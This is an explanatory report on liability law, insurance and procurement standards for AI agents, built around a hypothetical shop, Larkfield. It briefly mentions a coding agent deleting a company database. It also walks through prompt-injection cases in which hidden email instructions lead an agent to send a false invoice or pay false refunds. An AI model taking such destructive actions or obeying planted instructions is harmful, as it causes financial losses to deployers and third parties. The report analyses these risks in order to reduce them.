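According to August's summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a company that must pay for its users' losses improves its product but also raises the price, so that fewer people use the software and can claim. The summary concludes that welfare mostly falls and advises against this kind of liability where one user's insecurity endangers others. It instead recommends measures that get users to protect themselves, such as a discount for customers who agree to install patches promptly.

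Higher prices are especially a problem when customers' losses differ widely. Suppose a developer sells the same agent to nine small shops that each expect to lose $2,000 a year to attacks and to one bank that expects to lose $182,000. If the developer must repay these losses and charges every customer the same price, it has to raise that price by $20,000 a year, and the shops will probably stop buying. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, which studies a company with no rivals, also finds that differences between customers' losses are a key factor in whether liability works.

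Full compensation can also make customers careless. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a company and customers who can both invest in security. If the company is fully liable, it spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting damage. A minimum standard combined with partial liability can correct this.

Prompt injection looks more like the right-hand column of the table because, if it has no complete fix, there will always be another attack that works before anyone has a patch for it. An agent developer could still offer a similar discount to deployers that cap refunds and keep approval steps switched on. But the model is a weaker guide to what Larkfield should owe its own customers, because they don't use the agent and can't install anything to protect themselves.

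### Following one loss to the end

Suppose an email with hidden instructions makes Larkfield's agent send a false invoice to the timber yard. The invoice comes from Larkfield's real address, the timber yard pays $200,000, and the thief disappears.

The timber yard could sue Larkfield on several grounds. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that under American law, a business that delegates work can be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent without proper checks (negligent selection) or for failing to monitor it (negligent supervision). An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrongful acts at work even if it supervised the employee well (vicarious liability). If courts extended vicarious liability to AI agents, Larkfield would face something close to strict liability. Larkfield would argue in its defence that the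 loss is purely financial and that the timber yard should have telephoned before paying.

The timber yard could also claim that the agent was a defective product. Gabison and Xian explain that anyone harmed by a defective product can sue any company in the supply chain, usually without proving negligence. But software is partly a product and partly a service, and people harmed by a service normally do have to prove negligence. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts have usually treated stand-alone software as a service.

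Now suppose the court lets the timber yard sue Larkfield and finds the yard 25% responsible. Larkfield has to pay $150,000. It claims against the developer, whose contract limits claims to one year's fees, or $60,000. The developer then claims against the model provider, whose contract sets the limit at $20,000.

| Who bears the $200,000 | If the economic loss rule blocks the claim | If the timber yard wins against Larkfield |
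|---|---|---|
| Timber yard | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Larkfield | $0 | $90,000 |
| Agent developer | $0 | $40,000 |
| Model provider | $0 | $20,000 |

The developer could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply, by making the agent ask for approval before sending an invoice, but it bears at most a fifth of the loss. In principle, Larkfield and the developer could write a contract that puts the risk on whoever can reduce it at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian recommend leaving the division of liability to contracts, but only after courts and legislators have clarified who owes what. However, a small shop is unlikely to get a large developer to change its standard terms, and the timber yard has no part in the negotiation.

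### What courts have said about chatbots

The best-known ruling against a deployer concerns Air Canada. Its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy required him to apply before. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether or not it came from a chatbot, as Haykel reports. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

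The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Its ruling also rested on negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. So Larkfield would be in a stronger position if it had tested its agent well and a criminal had still hijacked it. A deployer also doesn't have to honour everything a customer tricks its software into saying. Haykel describes a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. Contract law rarely protects a buyer who knows that an offer is a mistake.

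Courts have begun to consider claims against suppliers too. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screens applicants, acted as an agent of the employers that used it and could share their liability for discrimination. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's death on the theory that its chatbot app was a defective product. Both were early rulings, and the Florida case ended in a settlement. In August 2025, an American jury for the first time found Tesla partly liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system, according to Haykel.

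The two cases involving deaths fit the traditional categories of tort law better than a false refund does. Even a court that accepts software as a product may refuse a claim for purely financial loss, which is mostly the kind of harm that agents cause in business.

### What European law will cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

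The directive removes much of the protection that software makers have enjoyed:

- A maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability.
- A court can take the maker's failure to meet safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account when deciding whether a product is defective.
- A maker can remain liable for a defect that it could have fixed with a security update.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its link to the damage, provided the victim shows that it is likely.
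- A maker can't reduce what it owes just because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

The rules leave the limit on financial claims in place. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for business and data used for professional purposes are excluded. A family whose home agent deletes their photographs may have a claim. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted the company database, would not, and neither would the timber yard that paid a false invoice. A leak of customers' details doesn't count as damage by itself, though the customers may be able to claim under the GDPR.

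The directive also applies to manufacturers, including makers of components such as AI models, rather than to ordinary deployers. Larkfield would owe nothing under it unless it had substantially modified the agent, so its best level of security spending would stay at $347,000. Agent developers would have more reason to test products that can injure people or damage their homes.

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by the same date. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Countries may also differ on whether a maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

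A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses as well. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business losses therefore remain subject to differing national laws. French law generally allows claims for purely financial loss caused by fault, while German law generally doesn't.

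### What American law covers

In the United States, most claims depend on each state's negligence and contract law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the other elements of the claim.

Members of Congress have proposed opposite changes. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs or missing warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Neither has become law, and both will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress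 ends in January 2027.

State officials can also act under existing law. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, which may lead to investigations under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

### Should liability be strict?

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its system, which is hard while there are few settled norms for AI safety. But Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

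Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes the economic case for strict liability when victims had no choice about being exposed to an agent. A cyclist can't avoid a car's software, and a patient may not know that a doctor used an agent. Leaving the loss with them creates no useful incentive, because they could do nothing differently. Developers and deployers can reduce the risk, so they should generally bear the cost.

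Herbosch treats a deployer's own losses differently. A business that chooses an agent can decide how far to rely on it, so the developer should owe the business less if the business was careless and had been told about the risks. For simple tools and well-informed buyers, accurate information and competition might be enough. As agents become more complex, buyers can no longer judge them, and the case for making the developer strictly liable grows. A developer also shouldn't escape liability just because its agent makes fewer mistakes than a person would, since a better agent may have been reasonably available.

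The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful agents, because it affects whether a firm uses agents at all as well as how carefully it uses them. With the best controls for each rule, agents have to bring Larkfield more than $1,018,000 a year to be worthwhile under a well-set negligence rule, and more than $1,689,000 under strict liability. If they bring in $1.5 million, Larkfield would keep them under the negligence rule but give them up under strict liability. Giving them up is right if nobody else benefits, because their total cost exceeds their value. But if customers also gain $400,000 from faster refunds, the agents are worth $1.9 million in all, and giving them up is a mistake.

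Herbosch acknowledges this problem. Reducing the firm's liability would account for the benefits to others, but victims who can't prevent the loss would bear more of it. Herbosch therefore suggests keeping strict liability and having society bear part of the cost through subsidies or compulsory insurance.

Ordinary damages don't work for a disaster larger than any company could pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for unusually dangerous AI activities, with punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose one in 1,000 accidents of some kind would cause $10 billion of damage, and the company responsible is worth $1 billion. The company ignores the $9 billion it couldn't pay, which averages $9 million per accident. Adding about $9 million to the damages for each smaller accident would make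 the company account for that risk while it could still pay.

A court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, which would usually limit them to about $450,000 after a $50,000 accident. Weil's argument applies best to developers of the most powerful models, and Larkfield's agents are unlikely to cause a disaster on that scale.

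Haykel considers immunity for firms that submit to outside audits and disclose their practices. This safe harbour would give firms a clearer target than "reasonable care", but its effect depends on what the auditor demands. If Larkfield otherwise faced strict liability, it would be willing to spend $794,000 on controls in return for immunity. It would spend up to about $1.57 million if required, so an overcautious standard could waste a lot of money. If publishing a report on its agents were enough to get immunity, its spending would fall back to $347,000.

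Haykel also discusses a no-fault fund, which pays victims regardless of who was to blame. Larkfield's customers could then recover $120 each without a lawsuit. If every firm paid the same fee into the fund, Larkfield would again stop at $347,000, because better controls wouldn't lower its fee.

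## Can insurance make firms secure their agents?

Insurance can make a firm spend more on securing its agents if the insurer checks the firm's controls and charges less for better ones. If the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, insurance makes the firm spend less. Cyber insurers mostly gave discounts too small to change what firms did, though they became stricter after heavy ransomware losses. Insurance written for AI agents is only a few years old.

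### What a policy does to Larkfield's spending

A breach would cost Larkfield $4 million, which a small firm might not survive, so Larkfield may prefer to pay a fixed premium every year. Suppose an insurer sees that Larkfield spends $347,000 on controls, which leaves an 11% chance of a breach. It offers to cover the whole loss for $447,000, the average yearly claim (ignoring the insurer's costs and profit). Once insured, Larkfield loses nothing from a breach, so it can save $347,000 by dropping its controls. The chance of a breach then rises to 50%, and the insurer can expect to pay out $2 million a year. This is moral hazard, which also made British banks careless about cash-machine fraud. If the insurer expects Larkfield to drop its controls and charges $2 million, Larkfield is better off without insurance.

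Insurers have two main ways to limit moral hazard. They can leave the first part of any loss with the customer (a deductible), or they can tie the premium to the customer's security.

| Larkfield's insurance | Spending on controls | Chance of a breach | Insurer's expected yearly claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $347,000 | 11% | – |
| Whole $4 million, fixed premium | $0 | 50% | $2,000,000 |
| All but the first $1 million, fixed premium | $124,000 | 22% | $671,000 |
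| Whole $4 million, premium equal to expected claims | $347,000 | 11% | $447,000 |
| The same, with Larkfield also liable and insured for outsiders' $12 million | $794,000 | 5.6% | $894,000 |

When the premium always equals expected claims, Larkfield pays for all the risk to itself and goes back to spending $347,000. It doesn't spend more because the insurer has no reason to charge for losses that neither it nor Larkfield has to pay. The premium raises spending to the social optimum of $794,000 only if the law first makes Larkfield liable for outsiders' losses.

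Insurance can also correct a weakness in liability law. Under strict liability, a firm with only $6 million to lose spends $448,000 on security, because it would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage. If it had to insure the full $16 million at a premium that tracked its security, it would spend $794,000. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and premiums tied to safety standards. Tying premiums to security matters because compulsory insurance at a fixed premium would compensate the victims but cut Larkfield's security spending to zero.

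Real policies leave much of the loss with the customer. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. If a fixed-premium policy paid 28% of Larkfield's $4 million loss, Larkfield would still spend $279,000, and its chance of a breach would be 13% instead of 11%. Moral hazard from ordinary cyber insurance is therefore probably modest. An insurer that pays so little of the cost also has less to gain from preventing a breach.

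### How cyber insurers set their prices

In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues examined the policies, application forms and pricing rules that American insurers had filed with regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss, and others adjusted it for the customer's revenue or industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers also used the customer's answers about its security. Schneier (2017) quotes the abstract of an earlier version of the paper in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*.

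Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, add that 45% of the pricing formulas in those filings ignored security. They also interviewed nine underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, in the Lloyd's of London market. Brokers often arranged a meeting or phone call so that larger customers didn't have to fill in a form, and some of the underwriters' questions went unanswered. One underwriter said a customer could buy insurance without naming the suppliers it depended on. If Larkfield bought insurance this way, the insurer wouldn't know which model Larkfield's agents ran on.

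Insurers gave only small discounts for good security. One underwriter said that keeping good logs wouldn't earn 10% off, and another said that meeting a security standard wouldn't earn a "massive discount". Woods and Moore judge that most controls cost far more than they save in premiums. Insurers also tended to reward security that customers already had, which the paper compares to offering students cheap cinema tickets in the hope that more people will go to university.

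Larkfield's premium would have to vary much more to reflect its risk. Spending $347,000 on controls cuts its expected claims by 78%, from $2 million to $447,000, but Trout and colleagues report cyber discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. If an insurer charged $2 million and gave a 25% discount for good controls, Larkfield would pay $1.5 million to insure an expected loss of $447,000. It would do better to leave, and the insurer would keep the careless customers, which is adverse selection again with the insurer in the uninformed buyer's position.

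Insurers rarely required customers to maintain their controls after buying a policy. In one well-known American case, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health because the company had kept factory settings and used systems that no longer received security updates, contrary to what it had written on its application. Many in the industry thought a competent negotiator would have had the terms that allowed this removed. Brokers have little reason to accept strict terms. Their commission is usually a percentage of the premium, so they earn more by negotiating broad cover with few obligations than by finding a cheaper policy with many.

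Woods and Moore found stronger evidence that insurers help after an incident, by providing lawyers and other specialists. If Larkfield's agent were paying false refunds, such help could stop it sooner. But expecting that help might also make Larkfield slightly less worried about having no refund cap.

In principle, an insurer can require several firms to invest in security together, which no single customer can do. In the earlier example of the timber yard and the cushion maker, each firm expects to lose $600,000 a year when neither secures its ordering agent, yet neither gains by securing its agent first. An insurer that covered both would expect to pay $1.2 million a year. It could refuse to cover either firm until both had spent $150,000 on security, and everyone would be better off. None of the nine underwriters mentioned this kind of interdependence.

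*On Cybersecurity Insurance*, by Schneier, quotes the paper's conclusion that cyber insurance is "a weak form of governance at present". The filings and interviews support that as a description of what insurers did, but they can't show how insurance affected the number of breaches, because neither study compared similar firms with and without cover.

### What changed after the ransomware losses

Woods writes in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that for about twenty years, customers and brokers looked for the insurers with the lowest prices and the laxest requirements. Better-informed insurers couldn't use what they knew, because a customer who disliked their questions could go elsewhere. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, ended this. According to Trout and colleagues, a surge of attacks in 2020 and 2021 drove premiums up sharply, and insurers came to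 agree on minimum controls such as two-factor authentication.

This fits what Woods and Moore had heard a little earlier from underwriters, many of whom wanted insurance to become scarcer so that they could ask tougher questions. It also suggests that insurers will relax their requirements when they are competing hard for customers again.

Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that stricter insurers reduce losses. The first compares the share of premiums that large American cyber insurers paid out in claims and related costs. The gap between the best and worst quarter of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Grouping insurers by their results guarantees some gap, and a few very large claims could widen it in a bad year. They argue that accurate pricing can't explain all of it. Even so, an insurer can do well without making anyone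 safer, by choosing customers who were already safe.

The second is a survey of German businesses, in which losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. The gap may exist because the insured firms were better run to begin with, or because insurers turned the riskiest applicants away. Insurance can even attract crime, since a criminal may demand more from a firm whose insurer will pay the ransom. Stricter insurers probably got some customers to adopt two-factor authentication, but neither comparison isolates the effect on losses. The effect on the whole economy must also be limited while insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, the range Trout and colleagues give.

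### Do certified firms make fewer claims?

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies basic controls such as firewalls and software updates. The National Cyber Security Centre reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without the certificate. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* presents it as proof that the scheme improves security.

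CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier NCSC figure with a clearer comparison. Certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. Differences in coverage therefore can't explain the gap, but differences between the firms could. Firms that volunteer for certification may already be careful. Those that receive insurance free with a certificate may also forget they have it, while those that bought the policy separately may have done so because they expected trouble.

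These differences could explain the whole gap only if they made certified firms a fifth as likely to claim. An effect that large seems unlikely, so the controls probably help, though by less than 80%. An insurer could measure the effect with a randomised trial in which it paid for some of its uncertified customers to get the certificate.

Larkfield could hold the certificate and still have an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email, so an insurer of agents would need different checks.

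### What insurers now offer for agents

Most insurance for agents is silent coverage, meaning the policy neither names nor excludes AI losses, so the insurer and the policyholder don't find out whether it applies until someone makes a claim. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow compares this to "silent cyber", which Lloyd's tackled in 2019 by requiring policies to state whether they covered cyber losses.

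Silent coverage weakens a firm's incentive to secure its agents without giving the insurer a chance to restore that incentive. If Larkfield thinks there is an even chance that its existing policy would pay the $4 million, it will act as though a breach cost $2 million and spend $216,000. Its premium won't rise in response, since the insurer never asked about agents.

Some insurers have responded with exclusions. In January 2026, new standard forms from Verisk, whose wording many American insurers use, let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, says the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. The exclusion would make little difference to the timber yard that paid a false invoice, because its loss was purely financial.

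W. R. Berkley's exclusion goes much further. It applies to policies that do cover financial losses, such as professional liability and directors' insurance. Alexandra Bretschneider, an insurance broker whom Davis quotes in *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, says the exclusion applies to almost any reliance on AI. In cyber insurance, however, Bretschneider has seen some insurers add wording to confirm that they still cover attacks by criminals who use AI. That wording helps a firm whose employee falls for a deepfake video call, but it leaves unclear whether the firm is covered when its own agent pays the thief.

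Other insurers cover AI losses, but only up to a lower limit. Regulation Tomorrow reports that such limits have begun to appear in cyber, professional and directors' policies. If a $4 million policy with a fixed premium paid at most $500,000 for an AI loss, Larkfield would bear the other $3.5 million and spend $318,000 on controls. A full exclusion would bring its spending back to $347,000. Exclusions and low limits are therefore better for security than silent coverage, but they may leave Larkfield unable to compensate anyone it harms.

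A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover specified AI losses, known as affirmative coverage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats, such as prompt injection and invented answers, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations. In 969 of them, the product was irrelevant to the threat or there was too little public evidence to tell. Of the other 461, the product expressly covered the threat in 52.7%, was silent on it in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%.

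| Product or exclusion | Public position | Threats, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's policy for AI agents | Covers | 44 |
| Coalition's AI addition to its cyber policy | Covers | 41 |
| Armilla's AI liability policy | Covers | 30 |
| Munich Re's guarantee of AI performance | Covers | 12 |
| Berkley's broad exclusion | Excludes | 39 |
| Verisk's general liability exclusion | Excludes | 3 |

The study coded insurers' public statements, including product pages, rather than the contracts that decide claims. If an insurer said publicly that a policy covered invented answers, the coders counted that as affirmative coverage even if the small print excluded most of it. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their affirmative share as an upper limit. Verisk's count of 3 is low because the coders included only the threats that its public wording directly captured, and a court might read that wording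 more broadly.

The 52.7% figure is consistent with the estimate that over 90% of exposure is silent, because the study gives a new policy with a handful of customers the same weight as standard cyber insurance, which thousands of firms already have.

Leung and colleagues also found that no product in their study expressly covered or excluded agents that can see private data, read text from strangers and communicate with the outside world. This combination makes an agent especially easy to exploit, and Larkfield's inbox agent has all three abilities. Leung and colleagues argue that the firm should remove one of the three before anyone prices the risk, and an insurer could make that a condition of cover.

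### How an insurer could price an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI agents and publishes AIUC-1, a standard for agents. To get certified, a company must pass an audit and reach minimum scores in tests that outside specialists repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other AI standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 sets minimum scores.

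An insurer could use such scores to set the premium. In the formula Trout and colleagues propose, the insurer multiplies the size of a typical loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses its agents. It then adjusts for the agent's design, the industry and the risk of many customers claiming at once, and adds a profit margin. Attacking the agent shows how large a loss could be, and testing it on ordinary work shows how often it fails. If Larkfield's expected claims are $447,000, a 20% charge for simultaneous claims and a 10% profit margin bring the premium to about $596,000.

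Testing has the advantage of examining the agent the customer has now, whereas claims records describe older ones. But a weak test could make the price badly wrong. In CAISI's test, new attacks succeeded about seven times as often as standard ones, so an insurer that relied on standard attacks might charge about a seventh of what it should.

For now, insurers mostly ask simpler questions. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes Panos Leledakis, an insurance trainer, who says colleagues in the industry are considering whether applicants have AI policies, access controls and staff training. Leledakis could not confirm that the answers regularly decide who gets cover.

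Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing agents from records of what they do. Their software sorts each logged action into a type, such as reading, sending a message or making a payment. It then scores the action, mainly by whether anyone could undo it and how much it could affect. Reading a file scores zero because it can't cause a claim by itself. The software combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim:

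expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a loss, v is how clearly the records tie the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the most the insurer will pay. E means the average over possible losses.

Suppose Larkfield's agent is about to issue a batch of refunds with a 2% chance of a $60,000 loss. With v at 0.8, ρ at 10%, a $10,000 deductible and a limit above the loss, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $720. A payment cap that kept the loss to $15,000 would cut the expected claim to $72. An insurer that could see the cap in the records could pass the saving on to Larkfield.

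In a simulated market of 25,000 tasks, charging every customer of the same product the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700, which this method reduced to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task, and some financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. When low-risk customers left, the price rose for everyone else, as in the market for lemons.

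The $569 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers' own rules generated the simulated losses and also supplied the information for the prices, so a close match was likely. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The test used no real insurance claims. On 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score did only moderately well, ranking the worse of two runs as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

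A second test used 1,000 real coding records with estimated losses. When the software could send risky tasks for review or run them in a sandbox, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. It sent 18.8% of tasks for review, while a panel of AI reviewers had to send 51.3% to get the same protection. Accurate prices alone left the worst losses unchanged, but the study assumed that customers wouldn't change their behaviour to get a lower premium. So it can't show whether such prices would lead Larkfield to add a cap.

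Xu and colleagues conclude that only agents with a defined job and limited permissions can be insured this way. An insurer can compare one refund agent with another, but it has no comparable history for an agent that might do anything. A firm that wanted cheap insurance would then have a reason to give its agent less access.

### Could the market grow up quickly?

Trout and colleagues make the most ambitious case for agent insurance. They think large companies could buy billions of dollars of affirmative coverage by 2030, compared with limits of up to $50 million today. For that to happen, insurers would have to share incident data, agree on clear policy wording, and keep testing agents after selling coverage.

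The lead author, Cristian Trout, and two of the other authors work for AIUC, which would profit from this market. The paper discloses this, and its many co-authors include Romanosky and people from insurers, universities and AI companies, though they don't all endorse every claim. AIUC's position also affects how much its certificate is worth. Leung and colleagues list AIUC among the specialist firms that sell policies backed by other insurers' money. Such a firm may earn fees from a policy without bearing most of the losses, which would weaken its reason to test honestly unless its contract with those insurers ties its pay to claims.

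The paper's best precedent comes from American medicine in the 1980s, when insurers and anaesthetists began to study confidential malpractice claims together to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training may explain part of the fall. The discounts were no larger than those in cyber insurance, so much of the benefit probably came from learning which practices worked.

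Insurers don't yet have enough claims involving AI agents to learn from. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record what an incident cost, and insurers have often kept their data private to gain an advantage over rivals. Major cyber insurers didn't set up a company to pool their data until 2021.

Agents also change faster than anaesthetics. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Larkfield might insure an agent that answers emails and renew the policy for one that negotiates with suppliers. Frequent testing and usage data from the model provider would help the insurer keep up. The usage data could show, for example, whether Larkfield had switched off a filter. Both add to the cost of the policy, and a small firm may decide insurance isn't worth the trouble.

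### When one flaw hits many customers

Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like Larkfield, each with an 11% chance of a $4 million breach. The insurer expects to pay $447 million a year. If the breaches are independent, claims will exceed $530 million in only about one year in 50.

But three model providers supply over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 firms use the same provider, and once in 50 years a flaw in its model causes a breach at all of them. Claims that year would total about $1.87 billion, including those for ordinary breaches at the other firms. Losses that hit many firms at once from a shared cause are called correlated losses. An insurer can't remove this risk by signing up more customers if the new ones use the same providers.

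To survive such a year, the insurer would need about $1.4 billion more in reserve than in an average year. If investors wanted a 10% return on that money, each customer would pay another $142,000 a year. None of the public products that Leung and colleagues studied covers this build-up of losses across many firms.

Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures that start with the model provider. Trout and colleagues consider this reasonable for a young market, and none of the shared flaws found so far has caused a catastrophic loss. But the exclusion is hard to apply. After a false refund, the insurer would have to work out whether the model was faulty or Larkfield had given it too much access, which may be impossible without good logs.

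Customers can limit the losses from a flaw in the model, even though they can't fix it. If half of the 400 firms had payment limits and access restrictions that held even when the model followed an attacker's instructions, only 200 would suffer a breach from the shared flaw. The extra reserve, and the charge to customers for it, would fall by half. An insurer therefore has good reason to offer larger discounts for controls that don't depend on the model than for those that do.

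## Can large buyers and product rules set a security standard?

A large buyer can make a product more secure for everyone if the seller finds it cheaper to ship one version than two. A product rule can also reach sellers that have no such buyer. Either way, someone has to check that the seller met the requirements, and past schemes have mostly left that to the seller or to assessors the seller pays. Most of what governments have published about agents so far is non-binding advice.

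### How one buyer can change everyone's product

Suppose an agent developer has 2,000 customers like Larkfield and also wants to sell to a government department. The department will buy the agent only if it has built-in payment limits and approval steps that a specialist has tested. Building and testing these controls would cost the developer $3 million. The shops can't tell whether an agent has them and won't pay extra for them, so the developer would leave them out if it sold only to shops. If the department's contract would bring in $5 million before that cost, the controls are worth building.

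The developer then has to decide whether to sell the shops the stricter version or maintain a second, looser one for them, which would cost $1 million a year. If the stricter version costs the developer an extra $300 a year per shop, mostly in support calls, the total for 2,000 shops is $600,000, so every customer gets the stricter version. If the approval steps annoy shops enough to raise the cost to $800 per shop in support and lost sales, the total is $1.6 million and the developer keeps two versions.

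The US government has used this method before. In 1993 it was the world's largest buyer of computers, and it ordered its agencies to buy models that met the Energy Star limits on power use while idle. Most manufacturers soon built the feature into their ordinary models, since it cost little and didn't take away anything customers wanted. Least privilege prevents an agent from doing some work that customers may well want, so sellers have more reason to leave such controls out of the ordinary version.

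A seller can also meet the wording of a requirement and ignore its purpose. If the department asks only for "a filter against prompt injection", a list of banned phrases would satisfy that wording.

A third problem is that certification costs about the same for large and small sellers. A $1 million certificate works out to $100 per customer for a developer with 10,000 customers, but $20,000 per customer for a start-up with 50. The start-up may give up on government work and leave it to a few established companies.

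A better product may not make Larkfield safer, because Larkfield can respond by spending less on its own controls. The table assumes the developer spreads the cost of its work over so many customers that the price hardly changes.

| What the standard adds to the product | Larkfield's own spending | Chance of a breach | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $347,000 | 11% | $1,342,000 |
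| Controls worth $200,000 to Larkfield | $147,000 | 11% | $1,342,000 |
| Controls worth $500,000 | $0 | 8% | $1,000,000 |
| Controls worth $794,000 | $0 | 5.6% | $671,000 |
| Settings that halve the price of Larkfield's own controls | $266,000 | 8% | $949,000 |

A modest standard saves Larkfield money but leaves its customers and suppliers no better off. To protect them, the standard has to provide more than Larkfield would have bought anyway, or make Larkfield's own controls cheaper, as a ready-made refund cap that it can switch on in a minute would. The second row understates the benefit to them where Larkfield can't cut its own controls to match. For example, the developer may have trained the model to resist hidden instructions, which Larkfield never paid for and so can't cut.

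### Who tested, and who paid

Four schemes have tried to set a security standard through buyers, or through companies that firms can't do without.

| Scheme | Who tests | Who pays the tester | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, for products | A licensed laboratory, whose work a government body certifies | The seller | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| PCI DSS, for firms that handle payment cards | An assessor for the largest merchants; smaller ones assess themselves | The merchant | About $225,000 a year for a large merchant's audit, in a 2010 Ponemon survey |
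| FedRAMP, for cloud services sold to US agencies | An accredited assessor, before an agency decides | The cloud provider | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars |
| US supplier attestation | Usually nobody; an executive signs a form | – | Mostly staff time |

Nobody seems to have shown that any of the four reduced breaches, though each left some evidence of how it worked.

**Common Criteria** is an international standard from the 1990s that replaced separate American and European schemes. Under the American scheme, the government ran and paid for the evaluations, which took so long that products were often out of date when they passed. The European scheme made the seller pay, and Common Criteria kept that arrangement, so Anderson's warning about lenient evaluators applies to it too.

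Windows 2000 earned a fairly high grade for security certification in 2002, against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 machines worldwide. The certificate was accurate, but it didn't cover that kind of attacker. An agent developer could similarly certify its agent on the assumption that all incoming email is honest. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the American part of the certification scheme had uncovered some flaws before products were sold but had no measure of whether it improved security overall.

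PCI DSS dates from 2004. The card companies impose it by contract, through the banks that process merchants' payments, and they can fine those banks when a merchant doesn't comply. A merchant can't easily refuse, since it would no longer be able to take cards.

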